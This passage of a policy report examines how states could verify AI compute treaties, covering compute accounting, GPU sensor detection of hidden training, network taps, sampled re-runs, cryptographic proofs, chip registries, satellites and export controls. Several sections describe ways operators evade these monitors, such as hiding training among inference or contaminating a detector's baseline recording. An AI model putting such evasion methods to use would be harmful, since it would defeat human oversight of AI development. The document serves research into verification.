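States can also rely on what they can see from outside. Satellites let states verify limits on missiles in fixed silos without on-site inspections, and Coe and Vaynman argue that this helped the first major US–Soviet arms limits succeed where an earlier proposal had failed. Open societies are easier to watch than closed ones. AI data centres are large and hard to move, which suits this method, but an outside observer cannot easily tell what the chips are doing, and an inspector inside may get close to model weights and military work.

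The parties could instead choose a limit that is easier to observe. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers might have verified a ban on all motor vehicles, civilian and military, without inspectors, but only by giving up the civilian benefits of cars and lorries. A cap on the total number of AI chips would spare a verifier from examining each training run, but it would also reduce the states' output by restricting medical research, business software and every other use of those chips.

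## Technical tests: the cost of checking declared computation

A rule can forbid particular uses of chips, such as very large training runs, instead of capping their number. The verifier then has to learn what the chips are doing. It can add up the computation, read sensors on the chips, record network traffic, repeat part of the work, or ask for a mathematical proof. These methods all start from what a developer has declared, so they won't find a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about.

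### Agreeing on what to count

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, want developers to count all the computation they use for a project, including abandoned experiments and the training of any "teacher" model whose outputs the final model learns from. They cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose makers reported direct development costs of less than $6 million but left out the cost of the stronger model that taught it.

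In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues recommend a much narrower count that includes only computation that directly changes the final model's parameters, which leaves out abandoned experiments. Casper and colleagues would exempt safety work that only reduces risks to society, so that the rule doesn't discourage it, but Erben and colleagues would not, because safety techniques often make a model more capable too.

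Suppose a developer spends 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP on its final training run, 0.1 × 10^25 on generating training data and 0.4 × 10^25 on experiments it abandons. Erben and colleagues would count 0.8 × 10^25. Adding the computation used to generate data, which the EU rule includes, brings the total to 0.9 × 10^25. Casper and colleagues would count all 1.3 × 10^25, which is over the EU threshold. Better measurement can't resolve these differences, because the parties disagree about which computation to count.

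The broader count closes loopholes but takes more work to verify, because a verifier needs records of nearly everything the research team tried, whereas the narrow count requires only the records of the final run. The additional records are also among the developer's most sensitive secrets. Casper and colleagues propose itemised reports in which developers justify every estimate and exemption so that an auditor can check them.

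### Adding up the computation

The cheapest check compares two estimates of the same training run. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both.

The hardware estimate multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, running time and utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the developer achieves. The parameter estimate uses the size of the model and of its training data:

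Parameter estimate = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model processes. The 6 in the formula is the sum of the operations needed per parameter for each token in training, about two to run the model forward and about four to work backwards and correct its errors. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would therefore need about 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues found that the simple formula gave a figure only about 6 per cent below that of a detailed calculation.

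The hardware estimate is less certain because utilisation typically ranges from 20 to 60 per cent. Ten thousand chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second could therefore perform between 0.5 and 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 29 days.

Honest estimates by the two methods can differ by a factor of two. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of a violation, so a developer that halved its true figure in one report would probably escape notice. They accept that comparing documents can't detect a developer that falsifies both sets of inputs consistently. Records from cloud companies would help, but about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and some developers belong to the same company as their cloud provider.

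A stricter form of compute accounting covers a whole site. The verifier estimates how much work the chips could have done, subtracts the declared work, and treats the remainder as possible hidden work. If the verifier knows utilisation only to within five percentage points, the ten thousand chips could do about 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP of hidden work in 29 days, an eighth of the EU threshold. Baker and colleagues list predicting a workload's best achievable utilisation and how much power it should draw among the unsolved research problems.

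### Reading sensors on the chips

A verifier can also look for physical signs of training. Most AI work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), which have built-in counters for power, temperature, memory use and similar quantities. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine of these counters once a second. They used data from more than 1,400 runs to build a classifier to distinguish training from inference (using a finished model to answer requests) and from work unrelated to AI.

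Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe around a GPU's power cable, recorded the current during permitted work, and had a program flag readings that looked different. The program needs no examples of forbidden work, and the operator can't falsify the readings through software.

| | Built-in counters (Rahman and Tajdari) | Supply current (Kimpson) |
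|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Nine Nvidia GPU models, with at most eight GPUs working together | One Nvidia H200 |
| Largest model trained | 70 billion parameters | 168 million parameters |
| Computing overhead | None measurable | None reported; the probe is outside the GPU |
| Training detected | 98.9% | At least 99.9% of five-second windows |
| False alarms | 3.06% of other work | One alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work |

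Reading the counters adds little overhead because they are always running. Rahman and Tajdari cite an earlier method that used a detailed profiling tool and added 1,200 to 5,300 per cent to the running time.

Training is hard to disguise because it takes about three times as much computation as inference for the same number of tokens. Rahman and Tajdari tested this over five rounds of inventing disguises and retraining a classifier to detect them. The classifier's average detection rate was 95.2 per cent for disguises it had not seen, excluding those designed with knowledge of how it worked. For unseen disguises designed with that knowledge, the rate fell to between 43 and 87 per cent. The hardest disguise to detect was a kind of fine-tuning that changes few parameters, mixed with a large amount of inference.

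If a 43 per cent chance of detection applied to an entire illegal training run, it would be slightly more than the 40 per cent needed to deter the provider in the EU example. A government seeking assurance about a rival would want a much higher chance of detection.

Hiding training among inference also slows the training down. Suppose a developer hides each training step among 20 inference batches of the same size, and a training step takes three times as long as an inference batch. Training then gets 3/23 of the computing time, or 13 per cent, so a three-month run takes almost two years. The developer loses less if the inference serves paying customers.

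Kimpson's method depends on an honest recording of permitted work. The operator can spoil it by running a little training while the verifier records. Adding 18 five-second windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold completely hid one kind of disguised training. Those 90 seconds of training also made alarms on permitted work rarer, so the verifier would have seen nothing wrong. Testing the system with undisguised training would not have exposed the problem either, because the system still caught that kind. The verifier therefore has to supervise the recording closely, and the computing overhead doesn't include that work.

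### Recording network traffic

Sensors can suggest that a chip is training a model, but they can't identify the model or its data. Network traffic can reveal more, and a device called a network tap can copy it as it passes through a cable. Taps are already common outside AI. For example, the stock exchange company Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices to copy and time-stamp traffic at its Frankfurt operation.

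In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes that taps send the verifier only a hash of the traffic. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the contents. The developer keeps the full recording. If the verifier later asks for part of it and the developer supplies a false version, the hashes won't match.

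A tap preserves evidence for a later check, so it has no detection rate of its own. Its costs are equipment, storage and physical protection, and they depend on which cables the verifier taps. The link between a group of chips and the outside world carries mostly requests, answers and files. The links among the chips carry far more data, and a verifier may need to tap them to check training. Cankaya's cost estimate for tapping outside links assumes that they carry no more than about 100 times the expected user traffic, but he lists the real mix of traffic as an open question. Baker and colleagues say that researchers don't yet know how to use the data passing between chips to confirm that a cluster ran only the declared work.

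### Re-running a sample

With a reliable record, a verifier can repeat some of the work and compare results. The developer first divides the work into segments and gives the verifier a hash of each segment's inputs and results. The verifier then chooses segments at random, after receiving the hashes, because a developer that knew the selection in advance could report only those segments honestly. The developer hands over the data for the chosen segments, and a computer the verifier trusts reruns them.

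Let f be the share of segments that the verifier re-runs and k the number that contain a violation. The chance that the sample misses all of them is (1 − f)^k, so the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^k

The table assumes that re-running a bad segment always exposes it.

| Segments containing a violation | Chance of detection if the verifier re-runs 1% | Share it must re-run for a 95% chance |
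|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 95% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 26% |
| 30 | 26% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 3% |
| 300 | 95% | 1% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 0.1% |

If a training run cost $200 million and re-running each segment cost as much as training it did, a 95 per cent chance of catching a violation that spans 300 segments would cost about $2 million. The same chance of catching one that spans ten segments would cost $52 million. Fine-grained rules therefore cost much more to verify than coarse ones. A developer can't fit an illegal run that occupies thousands of chips for months into ten segments, but might fit in a short round of fine-tuning on forbidden biological data.

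Here too, deterring a violation requires less re-running than detecting it with near certainty. If a 40 per cent chance of being caught is enough to deter a ten-segment violation, the verifier needs to re-run only 5 per cent of segments. The verifier must re-run more if the comparison is unreliable. If re-running exposes only 60 per cent of bad segments, a 95 per cent chance of catching the ten-segment violation requires re-running 43 per cent of all segments.

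The same arithmetic applies to inference, where a segment can be a single request. Cankaya points out that the number of checks needed to rule out a given rate of violations doesn't grow with the size of the data centre. If 3,000 random checks find no violations, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that they make up less than 0.1 per cent of requests.

But a small share of a large service's requests can still be a large number. Cankaya gives the example of a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that answers about 17 billion requests a day. About 11,000 clean checks would show that fewer than 0.028 per cent of requests broke the rules, which allows for almost 4.8 million forbidden requests a day. That precision may be good enough for a rule about which model a company deploys, but it is nearly useless for a rule against helping anyone make a biological weapon, where one answer could matter.

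### Making results repeatable

Re-running also requires a truthfully declared computation to give the same result twice, and AI models often don't. GPUs add numbers in different orders depending on how many requests they process together, which changes the rounding. A tiny difference can change one token, and every later token may then change too.

Forcing exact repeatability can add more overhead than the audit itself. *LLM-42* (2026) reports an overhead of up to 56 per cent for the repeatable mode of SGLang, a program that runs language models for users. The paper's own method checks the output in batches, goes back when it finds a mismatch, and adds less overhead when only some users need repeatable answers. That saving is of little use for random audits, because the provider doesn't know which requests the verifier will choose and so has to make all of them repeatable. An audit of 1 per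 cent of requests could then add overhead to all of the provider's traffic.

*MarginGate* (2026) reduces this work by rechecking only the steps at which two possible tokens were nearly tied. On Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, rechecking 18.56 per cent of steps was enough to restore repeatable output. The method covers only systems that always choose the most likely token, but many services choose partly at random.

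The verifier could instead accept some rounding noise. In *DiFR* (2025), the verifier gives a trusted copy of the model the same random seed and compares its predictions with the provider's output. The paper tested this on 4-bit quantisation, which stores each parameter with less precision to save money. Within 300 tokens, the comparison distinguished the quantised model from the original with an AUC above 0.999. (An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.) If the provider also supplied compact fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, two tokens were enough. The AUC doesn't give the false-alarm rate, which depends on the threshold the verifier chooses. With thousands of checks a day, even a low rate will produce regular false alarms.

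These measurements all concern inference. For training, Baker and colleagues list the further problem of detecting code and data that a developer has designed so that a dishonest run still passes when it is partially re-run.

### Cryptographic proof

A developer can also prove mathematically that a particular model produced a particular output, so the verifier doesn't need to run the model. With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier also learns nothing about the weights beyond what the proven statement implies, which could remove most of the security risk of sharing them. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that checking a proof takes little computation and that producing one is the bottleneck, so the developer does most of the computing.

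The time needed to prove a model's computation has fallen quickly. zkLLM, an earlier system cited by Cankaya, took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved the computation for 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, in 92.5 seconds on one newer GPU. That is 40 to 64 times faster per parameter and token, although some of the gain may come from the hardware.

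Solberg's proofs still take 41 to 50 times as long as the inference they verify. At 50 times, proving 1 per cent of requests would add half as much computation again. To limit the extra computation to 1 per cent, a provider could prove at most one request in 5,000. But sampling makes even expensive proofs affordable for coarse rules. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, so 3,000 of them would cost about $192.

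The chance of a false proof passing is negligible, but the guarantee applies only to a version of the model that Solberg rebuilt to use whole numbers. The rebuilt version's most likely next token matched the original model's 86.3 per cent of the time. The provider would have to serve this version, so customers would get a slightly different and perhaps worse product.

Solberg's proofs are not zero-knowledge either. He estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, which would happen on the second day at 11,000 proofs a day, so he recommends the system for models whose weights are already public. He also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that hides the weights. It has proved inference by Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion for each token. On one Nvidia H100, it handles 1,024-token passages at about 111 tokens a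 second, but by default each proof checks only one token of the model's output.

Some published timings are estimates from smaller tests rather than measurements of complete proofs. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates the time for a training proof by adding up times for individual operations on artificial data. *NanoZK* (2026) gives GPU times for a model the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but projects them from tests of smaller components on CPUs. It clearly labels these times as projections, but someone comparing only headline figures could miss that.

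### A design for rivals

Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combines taps, random sampling and re-running in a design for two states that don't trust each other's chips. He published it in 2026 as a working draft and asked specialists to find its faults. The design must work with existing AI hardware and keep all confidential data, even encrypted, inside the monitored site.

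A group of perhaps a few hundred chips sits inside a guarded perimeter. Taps on its outside links send hashes of the traffic to the verifier, while the developer stores the traffic itself and records what each part contains. When the verifier selects hashes at random, the developer feeds the matching data into a sealed audit room on its own site. The room contains at least three separate computer systems, one trusted by the developer, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each repeats the work and checks it against the rules. A short result leaves the room only if all the systems agree.

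The developer sees everything that the verifier's equipment sends out and can recalculate it, so the equipment can't easily leak secrets. But a machine rigged to give a wrong answer could still reveal one bit of information through the resulting failure. The two sides would therefore have to agree on how many failures to tolerate before they investigate. A low limit protects the developer's secrets but causes more investigations of genuine faults.

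Researchers have tested parts of this design, but much of it is still on paper.

| Property | Evidence |
|---|---|
| An auditor can reproduce a model's output exactly | Cankaya demonstrated this on a 4-billion-parameter model, with software not yet built for speed |
| An auditor can spot a compressed model despite rounding noise | Tested in *DiFR* |
| A filter can remove hidden messages from network traffic | Researchers built one on a reprogrammable switch, but nobody has built the fixed-circuit version that the design calls for |
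| Taps can copy traffic on the fastest internal links | Open question; an engineering company is studying it |
| Processors that distrust each other can safely check each other's hashes | Design claim that needs engineering tests and simulated attacks |
| Jamming and shielding can block nearly all hidden radio and power-line signals | Design claim without a hardware demonstration |
| The equipment costs less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent | Target, not a measured cost |
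| States can install it within weeks or months | Requirement, not a demonstrated result |

The design also does not specify how to investigate a mismatch, which could result from a false declaration, a software fault or a stray particle that flips a bit in memory. Cankaya wants the states to agree in advance on a process for determining whether the cause was an error or a violation.

### From one GPU to a data centre

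A false-alarm rate that is trivial in a laboratory can overwhelm verifiers at a large site. If Kimpson's rate of one alarm in 8.8 hours held for each of 10,000 GPUs, the verifier would receive about 27,000 alarms a day. At ten minutes each, investigating them would occupy nearly 570 people working eight-hour days. That rate is estimated from a single alarm, so the true rate could be far lower or several times higher.

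A verifier looking only for large training runs could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when hundreds of connected GPUs triggered alarms at the same time. This would remove most false alarms if they occurred independently, but a software update could trigger them on every GPU at once. Ignoring isolated alarms would also let small violations through, so fine-grained rules again cost more to enforce.

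Disguised training might be easier to detect when it uses more GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training spread over several GPUs, because the GPUs have to exchange data in recognisable patterns. They expect this to hold for larger clusters, but they tested no more than eight GPUs, all in one machine. They used only Nvidia hardware and did not test against evaders who write their own low-level GPU code, as a well-funded state could.

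Laboratory overheads are best read as a minimum, because they cover computation but leave out guards, inspectors, sealed rooms and the time of the people who investigate mismatches. Even the computing figures may assume unusually good conditions. *zkLLMPoT* reports times measured on a GPU that nobody else was using, and says the same work took up to 70 times as long when other users were active.

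The reported detection rates may be too high for a hostile setting. Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusts a disguise in response to the detector, and when Rahman and Tajdari did, their detection rates fell sharply. They also assume that the operator can't tamper with the counters, but ensuring this would require secure hardware, which they did not build. A state could buy the same GPUs and sensors, practise in private, and start cheating only once its disguise worked reliably.

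## Engineering estimates and treaty precedents: the cost of finding undeclared chips

Re-running work and reading sensors help only at a site the verifier can enter. The verifier has to find a hidden data centre first, and searching takes much more work than sampling. A known site doesn't need more random checks as it grows, but a hidden data centre is one building on a long list. If it is equally likely to be any building on the list, a verifier that wants a 95 per cent chance of finding it has to check 95 per cent of them, so the work doubles when the list doubles. The data centre may also not be on the list.

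Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, split the enforcement of an AI treaty into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing undeclared chips. They argue that the third task will fail first as dangerous training comes to need less compute, because small sites look like ordinary buildings. Yet the eight sets of proposals they compare concentrate on chips already under monitoring. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, plan for rules that also cover small data centres, since spreading training over smaller sites makes the search more expensive.

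### Tracking chips from the factory

A verifier can avoid much of the search by following chips instead of looking for buildings. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer this approach, partly because so few companies make the chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging used for the best AI chips. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon.

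A chip registry would give each chip an identifier at the factory and record its movements until it is destroyed. If the registry captured every new chip, the verifier would have to search for existing chips only once, when the treaty began.

For chips already sold, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies mainly on manufacturers' and distributors' sales records from the previous few years. It also suggests that governments buy broken chips cheaply and certify their destruction, so that nobody can repair them for use at an unmonitored site.

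Public records already show a good deal about who owns chips, but much less about where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. A separate Epoch project, which looked only for large facilities, found the buildings housing about 15 per cent of the total. Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, Epoch attributes 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners.

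Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. At the speed assumed in this report's first example, a million chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in about seven hours. Nothing suggests that the missing chips are all in one place, but the limit is too high to reassure a rival.

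A registry that accounted for 99 per cent of 20.2 million chips would still leave 202,000 missing, enough for twenty sites of 10,000 chips each. A 1 per cent error could be acceptable in a company's inventory, but probably not under a treaty on training runs.

Checking customs data is cheaper. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest looking for regions that import many more chips than their declared data centres need. They cite the US State Department's Blue Lantern programme, which checks buyers of American defence equipment before and after shipment. Investigators can use an import surge to decide where to look, but they still have to find the chips.

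### Asking a chip where it is

A location check measures how quickly a chip responds to a message from a server at a known location. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the response comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A slow response does not show that the chip is farther away, because the network may have caused the delay. The verifier therefore needs servers close enough to compliant chips that a fast response can confirm they are in a permitted country.

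*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that the software version would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. That covers setup and maintenance, but investigating chips that stop responding would cost extra. If faults or network trouble caused one in a thousand of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to stop responding in a month, someone would have to account for about 20,000 chips.

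The check also depends on a secret key inside each chip, which proves that the answer comes from that chip. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake that chip's location. Ansari expects that a state with a specialised laboratory could attack individual chips, but not realistically thousands of them. He considers a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture a more serious threat, because it could affect an entire production run.

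### Which mechanisms are ready

Ansari's paper, published in April 2026, rates 20 hardware-level mechanisms by how close they are to use. Some appear at more than one level because their simple version exists but their stronger version does not.

| Readiness | Monitoring and verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records; recognising AI workloads at cooperative providers; coarse power monitoring; trade-data analysis; physical inspection | Refusing cloud access; export controls; licensing based on developers' reports |
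| Near-term: needs engineering but no basic research | Customer identity checks; software location checks; chip registries; remote checks using the security features of existing chips | Limits on cluster size; control of chipmaking supplies |
| Needs research and development | On-chip counters of computation; proofs of training; sealed processors that watch an AI chip | Off-switches; remote disabling; licences that the chip itself enforces |
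| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several governments approve them cryptographically | Chips that limit their own networking |

Ansari finds that the mechanisms most useful for a treaty are the least mature. He cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that on-chip mechanisms would take leading chip firms 18 months to 4 years to develop, plus another 4 years to spread widely enough. If development started in April 2026, the mechanisms would be widespread enough between late 2031 and 2034.

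Other researchers are more optimistic because their estimates do not depend on a new generation of chips. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. Harack and colleagues judge states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but could after five years of serious effort. These estimates do not include the time governments would need to agree on the equipment.

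Ansari based his ratings on published work and his own judgement, without formally surveying experts. He left out the economic costs of the mechanisms, such as the extra chip area and power they use. A rating of "deployable now" therefore means that a technique exists, but not that governments can afford to use it at every site.

### Inspectors, power lines and satellites

Physical inspection needs the least new technology. Scher and Thiergart say it could begin immediately if governments let inspectors into data centres to count chips and install cameras that would show any being removed. Ansari agrees that inspection is ready but points out that it takes a lot of labour and cannot watch a site continuously. Inspections of declared sites help find undeclared chips only indirectly, when inspectors find that chips are missing from the count.

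A verifier can search for undeclared sites by looking for their cooling equipment. The table draws on Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis, which measures sites by how many Nvidia H100 chips would match their computing power. The last column again uses the chip speed from the first example.

| Size in H100s | Power | Cooling equipment visible outside | Data centres at least this large | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
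|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, unusual for such a small building | 335 to 1,325 | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets | No separate estimate | 9.5 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units, on a site the size of a shipping container | 10,000 to 30,000 | 8 years |

Satellite images work well at the top of this table. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a classifier by Joshua Clymer that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below that size. They acknowledge that their threshold of 10,000 H100s rests on this single analysis, and four sites is a small sample. Intelligence agencies may do better with secret methods, but Clymer's classifier was not tested on deliberately hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a verifier could not rule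 out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

The data centre counts come from a 2023 study by Pilz and Heim, who thought they had probably missed some company-owned and Chinese facilities. Even with a perfect list, inspectors would have to check between about 320 and 1,260 sites above 10 MW to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one illegal site. For sites above 0.1 MW, they would have to check 9,500 to 28,500.

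Electricity records have a similar weakness. A data centre draws power steadily, but so do smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of about 10,000 MW. A 0.1 MW data centre is hard to distinguish from millions of ordinary commercial customers. Ansari found no published study of how often other work is mistaken for AI training in power monitoring, so the number of false leads it would produce is still unknown.

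*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* observes that states can share electricity data more readily than most intelligence. The largest sites are also hard to miss, because a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city and needs visible transmission lines.

However, that proposal would monitor groups of chips equivalent to as few as 16 H100s, while satellites can reliably detect only sites about 600 times larger. A treaty with such a low threshold would have to rely on chip tracking and whistleblowers.

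### Whistleblowers

An employee may know about a violation that no instrument can detect. Whistleblower programmes need little equipment, and governments can pay the rewards out of fines. Wasil and colleagues describe a US case in which three people reported that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. The company paid $415 million to settle the case, and the whistleblowers received $83 million.

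The US Senate has passed a bill that would apply this idea to chip smuggling. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that whistleblowers would receive 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected. The Bureau of Industry and Security would have 120 days to set up a secure reporting site, and credible reports would have to lead to an investigation within 60 days. The House of Representatives had not yet voted on the bill when the article was published.

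Large projects are more vulnerable to whistleblowers than small ones. Suppose each employee has a 1 per cent chance of reporting a hidden site in a given year, independently of the others. With n employees, the chance of at least one report is

1 − 0.99^n

If each employee independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting an undeclared site, the chance of at least one report is 99 per cent for a site with 500 employees, 39 per cent with 50 and 10 per cent with 10. The 1 per cent is an invented figure, and the real chance would be much lower in a country that treats such reports as treason. A reward paid out of fines also has no obvious equivalent when the violator is a state.

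Combining methods improves the odds of finding a site, but by less than it would if the methods were independent. Three independent methods with a 30 per cent chance each would together have a 66 per cent chance. However, a small site has fewer employees, uses less power and needs less visible cooling, so all three methods are likely to fail together.

### The objection that compute is too general to control

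Mueller doubts that governments can control AI compute. As Ansari summarises his argument, AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it as a general capability would require total control of distributed computing infrastructure, which Mueller calls unrealistic at best. If he is right, every cost estimate for tracking specialised AI chips is too low, because it leaves out most of the computers that would eventually matter.

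Supporters of chip tracking reply that they need to govern only specialised AI chips, not computing in general. Harack and colleagues argue that these chips far outperform other hardware, so a rule on them covers most of the computing power that matters. A narrow supply chain also makes them easier to count than the world's computers. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore limit their analysis to AI accelerators and leave consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors for later research.

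This reply is persuasive for training runs that need thousands of the best chips. It weakens as better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, because the verifier then has to track smaller groups of chips and, eventually, more kinds of hardware. Ansari thinks frontier training could stop being physically visible within a decade if distributed training keeps improving.

Ansari also expects chipmaking to become less concentrated. He estimates that governments will lose the ability to impose hardware rules in about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and 2036 on optimistic ones. On-chip mechanisms that arrive between late 2031 and 2034 might therefore come just in time or too late. His dates are rough, but they show that delay is a drawback of verification, in addition to its expense.

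### Export control as a test

US export controls provide some evidence of how chip tracking works in practice. The Bureau of Industry and Security has several hundred staff and a budget of about $200 million a year to cover AI chips and many other products.

Estimates of chip smuggling differ widely because they measure different things. The non-profit research group C4ADS identified $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips moving through Southeast Asia in transactions between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. *Nvidia закручивает гайки* (2026) reports that, in a single case, US prosecutors accused people linked to the server maker Super Micro of a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. At an assumed server price of $40,000 per chip, those servers would hold about 60,000 chips.

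C4ADS also linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US and Singaporean authorities are investigating. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia says it has counted all its chips there. The purchases alone do not show that anyone diverted the chips. Still, the $13.4 million in traced shipments is far less than the $2.5 billion in one prosecution, which suggests that trade records alone reveal only a small part of the problem.

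In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require ways of verifying the location of advanced AI chips, and manufacturers would have to report credible information about diversion.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, but Congress had not yet passed it. Her sources for the agreement spoke anonymously about private negotiations. Congress has passed a defence package every year for half a century, so the bill had a good chance of becoming law.

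The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that carrying out the act would cost only $12 million from 2026 to 2031, based on the Bureau of Industry and Security's experience with similar controls. The bureau would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at an average of $240,000 each a year, to write regulations, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and report to Congress.

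This figure is little help in estimating the cost of tracking chips because it covers the government's spending, while exporters would have to add the security mechanisms themselves. The budget office also did not count new licence conditions as a cost to companies, because US law already requires a licence to export these chips. It found that private costs would stay below the legal reporting threshold of $214 million a year, but this finding applies only to firms that do not need a licence and may have to supply information.

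Nvidia and other companies had objected that chip tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible. Nvidia has since announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips must install its Fleet Intelligence software, which estimates where chips are and can support audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and that Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery.

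One hundred thousand chips is about 0.5 per cent of the 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch's count. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged the original version of the software unlikely to stop smuggling because operators could decline to use it. Making it compulsory for some customers removes part of that problem. The software still cannot disable a chip, and Nvidia has not disclosed what would happen to a customer that did not comply.

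### What existing treaty bodies can teach

Three international bodies already verify compliance with arms agreements. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) monitors for nuclear explosions.

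The IAEA, OPCW and CTBTO spend little compared with the cost of the weapons they help to limit. The IAEA spends about $200 million a year on nuclear safeguards, and the OPCW and CTBTO each spend roughly $80 million to $150 million a year. The IAEA makes roughly 3,000 field visits a year, while the OPCW inspects at most a few hundred industrial sites. The CTBTO relies mainly on a planned network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories. These budgets support Coe and Vaynman's view that the cost of paying inspectors seldom prevents an arms agreement.

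According to Ansari, the IAEA keeps accounts of declared nuclear material and combines them with inspections, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. In chip tracking, a chip registry would correspond to the accounts, and power monitoring would correspond to the environmental samples. The OPCW sorts chemicals by risk, which is similar to deciding which chips to track. Its rules also allow challenge inspections at sites that another state suspects.

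But chips are harder to find than the things these bodies look for. Nuclear material is radioactive, so border equipment can detect it, while an AI chip in a suitcase or a warehouse gives off no distinctive signal. A fixed network of distant sensors can detect a nuclear explosion because it shakes the ground far beyond the country that caused it. Such a network would not find a hidden data centre, which produces heat and uses electricity like many other buildings.

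Losing track of an AI model may also be harder to reverse than losing track of nuclear material, because a state that finds missing uranium can take it back but cannot be sure of recovering every copy of a model's weights. Ansari notes that the nuclear regime took decades to build and still has gaps, while AI changes much faster. Like the IAEA, an AI inspectorate would need consent from the states it inspected and would have no power of its own to punish them.

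### A small share of a large investment

A verification regime for AI would probably cost little compared with what the industry invests. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to figures the Financial Times compiled after their first-quarter results. A regime costing $1 billion a year, several times what nuclear safeguards cost, would equal about 0.14 per cent of that sum.

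If the whole $1 billion went on staff at the $240,000 a year that the Congressional Budget Office assumes, it would pay for about 4,200 people. That is between 3 and 12 people for each data centre above 10 MW in Pilz and Heim's estimate. If the regime had to cover every site above 0.1 MW, each person would be responsible for two to seven data centres. No money would be left for equipment, travel or the search for unlisted sites.

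The 0.14 per cent also excludes the disruption to the companies. If inspections kept 1 per cent of $725 billion worth of new equipment idle, that equipment would be worth more than $7 billion, seven times the cost of the regime.

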